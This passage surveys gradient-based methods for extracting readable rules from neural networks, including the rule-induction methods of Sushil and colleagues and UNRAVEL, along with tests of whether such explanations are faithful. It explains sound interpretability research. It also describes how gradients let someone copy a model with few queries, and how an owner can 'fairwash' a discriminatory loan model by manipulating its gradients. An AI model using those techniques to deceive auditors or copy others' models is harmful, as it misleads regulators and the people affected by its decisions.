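The two models' gradients differ for all 100 applicants, including the 98 on whom the decisions agree. Fidelity on the records can't show this difference because it compares only the decisions. The gradient also separates the effects of A and B even if no applicant has one feature and not the other. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models, describes gradients as the limit of smaller and smaller changes to the input. Taking the gradient amounts to changing A and B separately by a tiny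 amount and measuring how p changes. Someone who can only query p can estimate the gradient this way, one feature at a time, while someone who has the weights can compute it for all features at once by backpropagation, the procedure already used in training.

The gradient has to come from the network, not the surrogate. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026), researchers trained an image network to reproduce the scores that a language model gave to pictures of graphs, then used the image network's gradients to highlight parts of the pictures. On 60 held-out images, the image network's scores agreed with the language model's only to a limited extent. They add that even close agreement would not show that the two models rely on the same image features. In the loan example, the surrogate's gradient would point to B, which the network ignores.

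The network's gradient can also settle the tree learner's choice when A equals B in every record. If each feature is first multiplied by its gradient, B becomes a column of zeros, and no rule can use a constant column to separate approvals from refusals. The learner has to use A. (Jacobian matching, which trains a surrogate to have the same gradients as the network, would not work for if-then rules, because their output is flat between thresholds.)

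### From gradients to rules about words

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, turned this idea into a method for networks that sort documents by topic. Such a network receives one number for each word in its vocabulary. The number is zero if the word doesn't occur in the document, and otherwise it is higher for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. The method has five steps:

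1. For each document, compute the gradient of the output for the class that the network chose, with respect to every word.
2. Multiply each gradient by the word's value in the document.
3. Keep only the sign of the product: 1, −1 or 0.
4. Keep 1,000 words and discard the rest.
5. Fit rules that predict the network's outputs from these signs.

The table shows the first three steps for a document that a network classifies as "electronics". The numbers are invented.

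| Word | Value in the document | Gradient for "electronics" | Product | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| circuit | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 |
| just | 0.10 | −0.3 | −0.03 | −1 |
| battery | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product in step 2 is a common saliency score called gradient times input. According to the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), it marks a feature as important when both the feature's value and its gradient are large. Step 3 discards the size of the product. The product for "circuit" is 12 times the size of the one for "just", but each is reduced to either 1 or −1. Sushil and colleagues accept this loss because a condition such as "circuit = 1" is easier to read than one with a decimal threshold.

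Word values can't be negative, so for any word in the document, the product has the same sign as the gradient. In practice, a zero meant that the word was absent. A zero gradient could also produce a zero, but the researchers found this for only one word in one test document. The rule learner therefore receives the words in each document, divided into those that push the network towards its chosen class and those that push it away.

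Keeping only the sign makes the method less able to avoid the loan surrogate's mistake. A trained network is unlikely to ignore B completely. If the score inside the formula were 6A + 0.01B − 3, the gradient for B would be about 0.0005 instead of zero, so the sign of B would still be 1 for every approved applicant who has it. The method would then depend on step 4 to remove B.

Sushil and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the 1,000 words. The first, sensitivity analysis, uses the size of the gradients. With N documents and an output o_c for each class c,

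importance of word k = the largest value, over all classes c, of √((1/N) · Σⱼ (∂o_c/∂x_k in document j)²)

By this measure, A would be 600 times as important as B, so B would be an early candidate for removal. The second way is mutual information, which measures how much information a word's sign gives about a document's true label. A and B have the same sign for 98 of the 100 applicants, so B would rank almost as high as A on mutual information, and only sensitivity analysis would give a strong reason to drop B.

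For step 5, the researchers used RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. It sets some cases aside for pruning and grows a rule on the others, each time adding the condition that best helps separate the class from the rest. It then deletes conditions from the end of the rule as long as this improves the results on the pruning cases. Next, it removes the cases the rule covers and starts another rule. It stops when a new rule is wrong on more than half of the pruning cases it covers. The researchers ran RIPPER once for each class against all the others, so readers can understand the rules for electronics without first working through those for medicine.

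### The newsgroup experiment

The data were posts from four internet discussion groups on space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Each group had about 535 posts for training and 395 for testing, and the vocabulary had 30,346 words. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 against the true labels.

The rules reached a fidelity of 0.80, also measured by macro-F1. The table gives the results with mutual information. Precision is the share of posts the rules assign to a class that the network also assigns to it. Recall is the share of posts the network assigns to a class that the rules also assign to it.

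| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The rules are seldom wrong when they name a class, but they miss many posts. For example, 39% of the posts that the network classifies as cryptography match no cryptography rule. According to the counts published with the electronics rules, those rules agree with the network on 1,398 of 1,579 posts, a fidelity of 88.5%. Labeling every post "not electronics" would agree with the network on 74%.

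The score of 0.80 is optimistic because the researchers measured fidelity on the same test posts they had used to fit the rules to the network's outputs. They also ran RIPPER with 50 random seeds and many settings for the minimum number of posts a rule must cover, then kept the highest-scoring rule set for each class. The standard deviation across these runs was between 10% and 18%, depending on the class, so an ordinary run could do much worse. They chose the best set because a strange rule from a poor run might reflect RIPPER's settings rather than the network. This makes sense for describing the network on these posts, but it doesn't show how well the rules would match the network on new ones.

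Sushil and colleagues compared the best rule set with all the sets whose scores were within 1% of it. On average, these sets gave the same answer as the best one on 93% to 98% of posts, but only 48% to 90% of the rules were identical. The 48% was for cryptography, where the answers still matched on 97% of posts. The comparison counts two long rules as different even if only one condition differs, so it somewhat overstates the disagreement. Even so, using gradients did not remove the instability that Zhou and colleagues found in trees extracted from random forests.

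### Reading a rule aloud

The first published rule for electronics is "if just = −1 and use = 1, then electronics". It covers posts that contain both words, where slightly more weight on "use" would make the network's chosen class more likely and slightly more weight on "just" would make it less likely. The rule covers 24 posts, all of which the network classified as electronics.

Sushil and colleagues take this to mean that "just" lowers the probability of electronics. The word can still appear in a rule for electronics, because the −1 gives the direction of the word's effect on the network's output, while the whole rule describes which posts end up in the class. The sign depends on the network's gradient for each post, so a user can't check the condition by reading a new post and has to run the network first.

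Other rules work by elimination. One requires the word "used" and the absence of eight others, including "key" and "medication". The researchers suggest that the absence of "key" rules out cryptography and that the absence of "medication" rules out medicine. This rule is right for 36 of the 43 posts it covers. The rules for space are much simpler. With sensitivity analysis, 11 of the 13 name a single word, such as "orbit", "moon" or "shuttle".

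The researchers also fitted rules to the true labels of the training posts, once with plain words and once with gradient signs, to find out which patterns the network had picked up from the data. Both lists for electronics had 11 rules before the final "others", and they shared three, including "if circuit, then electronics". Those three could have come from the posts alone, so finding them in an explanation is little evidence of how the network itself works.

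Another limitation the researchers mention is that if several words nearly always occur together, RIPPER may put only one of them in the rules. In the loan example, a network that relied on both A and B could therefore get a rule that mentions only A, even though both gradients were large.

### UNRAVEL

The 2018 method works only on networks that take one number per word and ignore word order. Many text networks instead read words in sequence and represent each word by an embedding, a list of perhaps 100 numbers that the network learns in training. In 2020, Sushil and colleagues introduced UNRAVEL, a version of the method for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (Sushil, Suster and Daelemans, 2021) presented the work at a workshop on biomedical language processing.

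With embeddings, each word has a separate gradient for every number in its list, and these numbers mean nothing on their own. UNRAVEL has to pool them into one score per word. If e_d is number d of the embedding and g_d is its gradient, the researchers considered three ways to do this:

- sum of squares: Σ g_d²
- plain sum: Σ g_d
- dot product: Σ e_d · g_d

Suppose a word has the embedding (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and the gradients (0.4, −0.1, −0.5). The gradients' sum of squares is 0.42, their plain sum is −0.2, and their dot product with the embedding is 0.2. The sum of squares can never be negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. The other two can, but here they have opposite signs. Sushil and colleagues found that the signs often differed in real text, because embeddings contain negative numbers. They chose the dot product, which is gradient times input summed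 over the embedding's dimensions.

UNRAVEL next accounts for word order by using skipgrams, which are short sequences of words that may have gaps. Its skipgrams contain one to four words and skip at most two, so the phrase "no signs of infection" contains the skipgram "no infection". A skipgram's score is the average of its words' scores. If "no" scores 0.6 and "infection" scores 0.2, then "no infection" scores 0.4.

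UNRAVEL keeps the 50 skipgrams with the largest absolute scores in each document. From these, it keeps the 5,000 with the largest totals over all the training documents. It then reduces each score to one of five levels: strongly negative (−−), weakly negative (−), absent (0), weakly positive (+) and strongly positive (++). This preserves some of the information about size that the 2018 method discarded.

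A program called PART then fits the rules. It builds part of a decision tree, turns one path into a rule, removes the cases that the rule covers and repeats this on the rest. The researchers say that users can understand each rule regardless of the order. But they also describe their second published rule as applying to the documents that the first did not cover, which is the safer way to read a decision list.

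UNRAVEL also corrects the main weakness of the newsgroup experiment. It fits the rules to the network's outputs on the training documents, chooses PART's settings on a validation set, and measures fidelity on test documents not used in either step.

### A dataset with a known labelling rule

People are poor judges of whether an explanation of a network is right, because a network can learn correct patterns that people find strange. Sushil and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they knew how the labels arose, using sepsis screening guidelines and short sentences from MIMIC-III, a large collection of intensive-care records.

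Each of 50,000 documents has 17 sentences. One mentions an infection, such as meningitis or endocarditis. Six cover signs of inflammation, one sentence for each:

- abnormally low or high body temperature
- an abnormal white blood cell count
- altered mental status
- a fast heartbeat
- fast breathing
- high blood sugar

The other ten sentences mention none of these terms. A further 20,000 documents contain only sentences without the terms. A language-processing tool then checked which terms were negated, as in "no signs of infection". The label is "septic" if the infection and at least two of the six signs are not negated, and "non-septic" otherwise. Under this rule, 49% of the documents were septic.

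The researchers first used the dataset to compare the pooling methods, counting how many of the words that determined each label were among the highest-scoring words. The dot product did best for all four networks they trained. For one network, it found 50.2% of these words, compared with 38.2% for the sum of squares and 33.5% for the plain sum. A larger network, the most accurate of the four, matched the list only about half as well, although its accuracy was almost five points higher. The list was imperfect because it left out punctuation that marks where a negation ends, but the larger network may also have relied on other words, predicting the labels well without following the rule that produced them.

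The main experiment compares UNRAVEL with rules that are fitted to the same networks' outputs using only skipgrams, without gradients. The table reports fidelity as the macro-F1 score, in percent, of the rules' predictions against the network's outputs on test documents.

| Hidden units | Embedding size | Network accuracy | Fidelity without gradients (rules) | UNRAVEL fidelity (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
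| 100 | 100 | 96.5% | 75.7 (63) | 98.9 (32) |
| 100 | 50 | 95.5% | 77.7 (60) | 99.5 (13) |
| 50 | 100 | 92.0% | 83.2 (26) | 99.97 (2) |
| 50 | 50 | 92.4% | 84.3 (46) | 98.2 (49) |

UNRAVEL's fidelity was between 14 and 23 points higher than that of the rules learned without gradients, and it needed fewer rules for three of the four networks. Sushil and colleagues conclude that the gradients give the rule learner a useful additional cue. But the two methods also differed in other ways. The rules without gradients used the most frequent skipgrams and recorded only whether each was present, while UNRAVEL used the most important skipgrams and had five levels. A fairer test would give both methods the same 5,000 skipgrams. If the gap shrank a lot, most of UNRAVEL's advantage would come from its choice of skipgrams.

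Some of the rules resemble the labelling rule. The first rule published for the most accurate network outputs "septic" if "infection", "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) and "altered" all have strongly positive scores and several phrases such as "no infection" are absent. "Altered" comes from "altered mental status", so the rule requires one infection and two signs of inflammation, none negated. The second outputs "non-septic" if five terms, including "meningitis" and "hyperglycemia", are all absent, which fits the 20,000 documents without any medical keywords. Together the two rules cover about 60% of the training documents and are right every time.

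The network with only two rules is harder to explain. Writing "at least two of six signs" using only "and" takes 15 conjunctions, one for each pair of signs, before the infections and negations are added. Two rules are far too few, so either that network computed something simpler than the labelling rule, or the scores already revealed its output, a problem called label leakage.

Word order contributed little to fidelity. When the researchers used single words instead of skipgrams, fidelity was between 97.2% and 99.97%. They preferred skipgrams because skipgram rules were easier to understand. In one single-word rule, "no" is strongly positive, but the rule doesn't show what the "no" refers to.

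### Hospital notes and film reviews

The researchers then tried UNRAVEL on real hospital notes from the same records and on a standard set of film-review sentences. In the first hospital task, the network read a patient's discharge note, the summary written at the end of a stay, and decided whether the patient had sepsis. In the second, it read the patient's last note other than a discharge note, excluding categories such as social work and nutrition.

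| Task | Method | Fidelity (macro-F1) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | Skipgrams without gradients | 61.7% | 825 |
| Discharge notes | UNRAVEL | 97.9% | 16 |
| Other notes | UNRAVEL | 77.3% | 196 |
| Film reviews | Anchors | 70.3% | 10 |
| Film reviews | UNRAVEL | 80.2% | 87 |

The difference is largest on the discharge notes. Only about 10% of the patients had sepsis, and always giving the same answer would get a macro-F1 of roughly 50%, so the 825 rules built without gradients did only moderately better than that. UNRAVEL's first rule outputs "septic" if the skipgram "sepsis major surgical" has a strongly positive score. It covers 209 training notes and matches the network's output on all of them. The phrase probably spans two sections of a form, the patient's complaint ("sepsis") and the major surgical procedures listed after it. The network had apparently learned to detect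 diagnoses already written in the notes. About 70% of the septic patients' discharge notes mention sepsis directly, compared with 13% of the others.

This is a practical use for the rules even if they miss other things the network does. Sushil and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete such direct mentions and train a new network that has to rely on the patient's condition. The developer can first test the rule by deleting the word "sepsis" from these notes and running the existing network again.

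The other notes mention sepsis for only 17% of septic patients, so they gave the network less evidence. The network's F1 for sepsis was 0.27, against 0.41 with discharge notes. Even with 196 rules, UNRAVEL had a fidelity of only 77.3%. The rules mostly excluded sepsis when terms such as "pyelonephritis", a kidney infection, were absent. The method without gradients had not finished after several weeks, so its fidelity can't be compared with UNRAVEL's.

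For the film reviews, the researchers compared UNRAVEL with Anchors, a method that finds a short rule for one prediction at a time and then selects a few of these rules to represent the whole model. UNRAVEL's fidelity was about ten points higher, but it used 87 rules and Anchors used ten, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at a given size. The content of the rules is more telling. Those from Anchors include "if *a* is present, then positive" and "if *the* is present, then negative", and many sentences contain both words. One of UNRAVEL's outputs "negative" if "dull" is strongly positive and nine terms are absent, among them "worst", "stupid" and "pointless". ("Positive" here means that "dull" pushed the network towards its chosen class.)

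### Putting the conditions back on ordinary features

Both methods by Sushil and colleagues produce conditions about saliency scores, which a user can't check without the network. Several later methods use saliency scores only to choose the features, and their conditions are about the features' ordinary values.

*CFIRE* builds its rules from features that recur in many single-case explanations. These explanations can come from different local explainers, including integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. In tests on 14 datasets, the researchers found that being able to choose among local explainers greatly helped make the rules faithful, compact and complete. The rules apply only within the range of values in the data, so they don't cover more extreme cases.

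Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, use gradients to translate rules. They train a network that represents each patient by a list of 16 to 128 internal numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, and fit a small decision tree to these numbers. A resulting rule might be "diabetic if z₅ > 0.44 and z₁₁ ≤ −0.21", which means nothing to a doctor. To translate it, they score each ordinary feature x for its effect on each internal number z in the rule:

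score = |∂z/∂x| · |x|

They score each feature by averaging this over the internal numbers in the rule and combining the average with the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each feature contributes to the patient's representation. They then fit a tree on the five highest-scoring features, with at most two checks per path, to predict which patients satisfy the original rule. The diabetes rule becomes "diabetic if glucose is above 127.5 and body mass index is above 29.8".

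The next table gives each kind of rule's average score against the true labels. The score is the average of the share of people in the class whom the rule covers and the share of people outside the class whom it leaves out, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Dataset | Rules from ordinary features | Rules from internal numbers | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (768 women) | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
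| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare nerve disease | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Income | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes (telephone survey) | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

On heart disease, the translation lost most of the original rules' quality. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues suggest that the network combined small contributions from many features, which two conditions can't reproduce. On four other datasets, the translated rules did much better than the originals. That is useful for diagnosis, but it also means that the translations are not close copies. In the telephone survey, the gap of 0.21 implies that a rule and its translation give different results, on average, for at least a fifth of the people in one of the two classes. The researchers describe the translated rules as independently trained trees,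 not as approximations of a black box. In Zhou's terms, this is rule extraction using a network, and the scores don't measure fidelity to it.

*GRAFT* (2026) uses written descriptions instead of exact conditions to explain networks that classify the items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It uses integrated gradients to find the most important words for each class, and a language model turns them into two or three sentences about what papers in that class have in common. If the top words are "reward" and "policy", the sentences might describe papers about learning from rewards. These descriptions are easy to read, but without thresholds they don't give a definite output for a particular paper, so someone has to decide how to apply them before their fidelity can be measured.

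For large language models, some researchers get importance scores by querying the model instead of computing gradients. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies models that judge whether a text is harmful. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The method prompts a second language model for concepts that could explain the decision. It then uses LIME to find the words that influenced the judge, here "cut off", and discards any concept that these words don't support. It merges the remaining concepts from many texts into a global set of rules. LIME plays the same role here as the gradient in UNRAVEL, because it ties the rules to words that affected the output.

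Gajcin and colleagues compared these rules with those from GELPE, a method introduced in *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024). GELPE combines local explanations, which may disagree with one another, into a short logic program. For one judge model, the new rules agreed with its decisions on 71% to 98% of texts across seven datasets, against 22% to 71% for GELPE. For a second judge model, GELPE did slightly better on several of the same datasets.

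*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also uses skipgrams. It derives rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" from the weights of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. The method uses neither gradients nor a surrogate fitted to outputs. Each rule describes one component inside the model, while UNRAVEL's rules describe the whole network's output.

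## What can gradients reveal about a network, and what can they not?

A single gradient query can replace hundreds of output queries because it returns a number for every feature. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured the difference in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* by counting the queries needed to copy a model without seeing inside it.

The loan network is the simplest case. For an applicant with A, it returns a probability of 0.953 and gradients of 0.27 for A and 0 for B. The slope of the probability curve there is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, and dividing the gradients by it gives the weights 6 and 0. The score behind a probability of 0.953 is 3, so the constant is 3 − 6 = −3. One query with gradients therefore gives the whole formula, while recovering a linear model from outputs alone needs about one query per feature.

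### Copying a network with hidden units

Milli and colleagues also studied networks with one layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(aᵢ · x, 0)

Here aᵢ is the list of weights into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight from that unit to the output. A unit of this kind, called a ReLU, outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and passes the sum on otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, f is linear and its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢaᵢ. The copying procedure looks for these jumps:

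1. Draw a random line through the input space.
2. Search along it, halving the interval each time, for two points that are very close but have different gradients.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get wᵢaᵢ, up to its sign.
4. Repeat until all h units have turned up.
5. Solve a set of linear equations in the network's outputs to find the signs.

For example, the gradient of f = 2 · max(x₁, 0) + 3 · max(x₂, 0) is (0, 3) at (−1, 2) and (2, 3) at (1, 2). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's contribution to the gradient.

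The number of gradient queries grows in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of features d. With outputs alone, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to d · h. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, h log h is about 460 and d · h is 78,400, and the true counts are some multiple of these. The proof assumes that no unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights.

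For larger networks, the researchers simply trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients.

| Network | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional | Small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

The saving was smaller for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where copying to 75% accuracy took about a tenth as many queries. All these experiments measured the copy's accuracy on true labels, so they show that the copy did the task about as well as the original. They don't show that it computed the same function, which only the theorem guarantees.

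*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack that uses gradients to copy a model without any of its training data. A company that publishes gradients may therefore be allowing others to copy its model.

Gradients make copying a network faster, but with enough queries, someone could get the same information from its outputs. Milli and colleagues prove that their procedure still works with gradients estimated from outputs, though it then needs about d times as many queries. When someone fits rules to a fixed set of records, gradients add information about nearby inputs that the records don't contain. *GRAFT* uses this to audit graph neural networks. If someone plants a misleading feature in one class, counting features will find it because it is frequent there, but the gradient also gives evidence that the network relies on it.

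### Two procedures with the same gradients

Because gradients depend only on the function, they can't distinguish two ways of computing it. The absolute value of a number x, which is x without its minus sign, is a small example. One network computes it with two hidden units:

max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)

Another uses one hidden unit and a direct connection from the input to the output:

2 · max(x, 0) − x

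| x | Two-unit network: its units | One-unit network: its unit | Output of both | Gradient of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Backpropagation passes through the hidden units, but the gradient at the input is only the sum of the contributions from each path. At x = 3, the two-unit network's gradient is 1 + 0, with one term for each unit. The one-unit network's is 2 − 1, where the 2 comes through the hidden unit and the −1 through the direct connection. Both sums equal 1, so the input gradient at this point does not distinguish the two networks.

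An engineer with access to the hidden units can tell the two networks apart by switching off the unit that computes max(x, 0). The output at x = 3 then becomes 0 in the first network and −3 in the second. The copying procedure of Milli and colleagues recovers individual hidden units because the theorem assumes that the network has no direct connections and no pairs of units like x and −x.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that feature scores not depend on how a network computes its output. Under their axiom of implementation invariance, two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical scores. They reason that a feature score assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so the wiring in between is irrelevant. Training may also end at either of two sets of weights for the same function, and they think it undesirable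 for explanations to differ depending on which set it reaches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates the axiom as a requirement that scores not depend on any aspect of the implementation.

The axiom that equivalent networks must receive the same scores is reasonable for someone asking which features affect a loan decision, but it prevents the scores from showing which mechanism a network uses. Methods that violate the axiom are not necessarily better guides to mechanism. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass importance backwards through the layers, can give different scores to equivalent networks. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, this happens because they replace gradients with differences over larger steps, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. A difference in scores may therefore come from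 how these methods calculate importance rather than from how the networks work.

### Changing the gradients and keeping the outputs

A network's owner can also alter its gradients without changing its decisions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose model discriminates against women. Its score is

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

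where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 40% of income, so 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score:

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income + 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the gradients are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. If an analyst kept only the two features with the largest gradients in magnitude, as the sensitivity analysis in Sushil and colleagues' 2018 method would, the analyst would discard gender before learning any rules.

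The new gradients are correct, because the score would change greatly if someone changed an applicant's taxes and left the income alone, but applicants with such mismatched taxes and income never occur.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that realistic inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional space, as photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. For any network that takes these inputs, another has the same outputs on the surface and gradients close to any target the network's owner chooses. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. With 1,000 pixels and a 20-dimensional surface, this bound is 0.02. This is possible because training fixes the gradient only along the surface, and most directions lead off it.

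Researchers retrained image classifiers until their saliency maps showed the number 42, whatever was in the picture. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network produced misleading maps for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods.

As a defence, they propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface on which the data lie. In the bank example, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, for both the original and the manipulated model. Images require estimating the surface first, which took about 48 hours on four processors for one dataset. The resulting maps were considerably harder to manipulate, though not immune.

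The defence has another drawback, which appears if A equals B in every record of the loan example. The raw gradients are 0.27 for A and 0 for B, and the reason for using gradients was that they could separate the two. In the records, A and B always change together, so projection gives 0.135 to each. The projected gradients are harder for the bank to manipulate but no longer separate A from B, while the bank can set the raw ones at will. A milder form of the same problem affects networks that nobody has manipulated. Their gradients off the surface are largely an accident of training, and Anders and colleagues think this is one reason why saliency maps look noisy.

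### Where the output is flat

A feature can decide the output and still have a gradient of almost zero. Suppose the loan network relied on A more strongly, with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−(20A − 10)). An applicant with A would then get a probability of 0.99995, and the gradient for A would fall from 0.27 to about 0.0009, because a probability that close to 1 can hardly rise further.

Taking the gradient of the score inside the formula, 20A − 10, solves this case, since that gradient is always 20. It doesn't help when the flat part lies deeper in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

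f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Replacing x with A + B gives a network in which either feature is enough. For an applicant with both, both gradients are zero, so a gradient-informed method would record that neither matters.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a feature by the average gradient on the way from the reference input to the actual input. As the feature goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the difference between the two outputs. In general, the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the outputs.

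Integrated gradients only partly solves this problem, because the score depends on the reference. If the reference is x = 1.5, the gradient is zero along the whole line, so the score is zero too. Even with an agreed reference, there can be several defensible ways to divide the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one method over the other somewhat subjective.

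### Tests of gradient explanations

Gradient-based scores have had mixed results in recent tests on ordinary networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a faint watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the class. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it didn't appear at all. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer helped to predict the class.

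The researchers then applied five scoring methods, including integrated gradients, to pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Someone who concluded from a highlighted watermark that the network used it would have been right about the first group of networks and wrong about the others.

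None of the five methods is the plain gradient. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the reference, so pixels with large values tend to get large scores regardless of what the network learned. Watermarks received much less importance when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers, which is consistent with this explanation. Gradient times input, which both of Sushil's methods use, likewise multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

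The sign of a score may be less reliable than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores of 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing each feature. The size of the scores from integrated gradients correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.26 to 0.28, but the scores predicted the direction of the effects no better than chance. This is discouraging for the 2018 method, which keeps only the sign, although scores for words in a document may behave differently from scores for internal features.

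Smoothing makes saliency maps easier to read, but the smoothed map explains a surrogate rather than the network itself. SmoothGrad, a common technique, averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of an input. This average equals the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same copies. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) therefore treat this function as a surrogate and measure an "explanation gap" between it and the network. They found that ReLU networks have grainy gradients because their outputs change sharply, so smoothing leaves part of the network's behaviour out of the explanation. They also trained networks with a smoother kind of unit, whose raw gradients are simpler, but as with tree regularisation, the simpler explanation describes the newly trained network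 and not the original.

Researchers also have no single agreed test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a network approves a loan for anyone who has both A and B, or both C and D, and an applicant has all four. Sufficiency measures whether the features in an explanation are enough on their own to get the loan, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them changes the decision. The explanation "A and B" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the applicant would still qualify with C and D. The explanation "A and C" does badly on sufficiency but well on comprehensiveness, because removing those two features breaks up both pairs.

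### When the saliency score gives away the answer

The most serious concern about the rules of Sushil and colleagues is label leakage. Both of their methods compute saliency scores for the class that the network predicted, then fit rules that predict that class from the scores. The argument below starts from their definitions, but they do not make it themselves.

Take a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and its probabilities are

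p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−s) and p(no) = 1 − p(yes)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount:

gradient of p(yes) for feature k = w_k · p(yes) · p(no)

gradient of p(no) for feature k = −w_k · p(yes) · p(no)

Probabilities are positive, so the sign of gradient times input for the predicted class is

- the sign of w_k · x_k if the prediction is "yes"
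- the opposite sign if the prediction is "no"

The sign therefore flips when the prediction flips, even if x_k never changes. For example, we can add a feature C to the loan network that equals 1 for every applicant, such as having signed the form. The score becomes 6A + 0.5C − 3.

| Applicant | Decision | Probability of approval | C | C's score, for the predicted class | C's score, always for "approve" |
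|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has A | approve | 0.971 | 1 | +0.014 | +0.014 |
| Lacks A | refuse | 0.076 | 1 | −0.035 | +0.035 |

The rule "approve if C's score is positive, otherwise refuse" has a fidelity of 100%. But everyone has signed the form, so C can't be why the network approves some applicants and refuses others. The weight of C doesn't matter either, because a method that keeps only signs treats 0.014 like any other positive number. The rule matches the network every time because the sign of C's score encodes the network's decision.

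The leak also makes the bank's manipulation harder to notice. With gender removed from the features, a rule based on income itself would match the model's decisions poorly, because income hardly affects them. But everyone's income is positive and has a positive weight, so the rule "approve if income's score is positive" would again match every decision.

### Signs of leakage in the published rules

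The leak is somewhat limited in text because a word that is absent from a document has a score of zero whatever the prediction. It should still occur for words that are present. One of UNRAVEL's rules for film reviews, published by Sushil and colleagues, outputs "negative" if a question mark has a strongly positive score. It covers 82 sentences and is right about 81 of them. If question marks always pushed this network towards "negative", a question mark in a review that the network still classified as positive would have a negative score, and the rule wouldn't apply. The rule would exclude these exceptions because the score already depends on the network's prediction.

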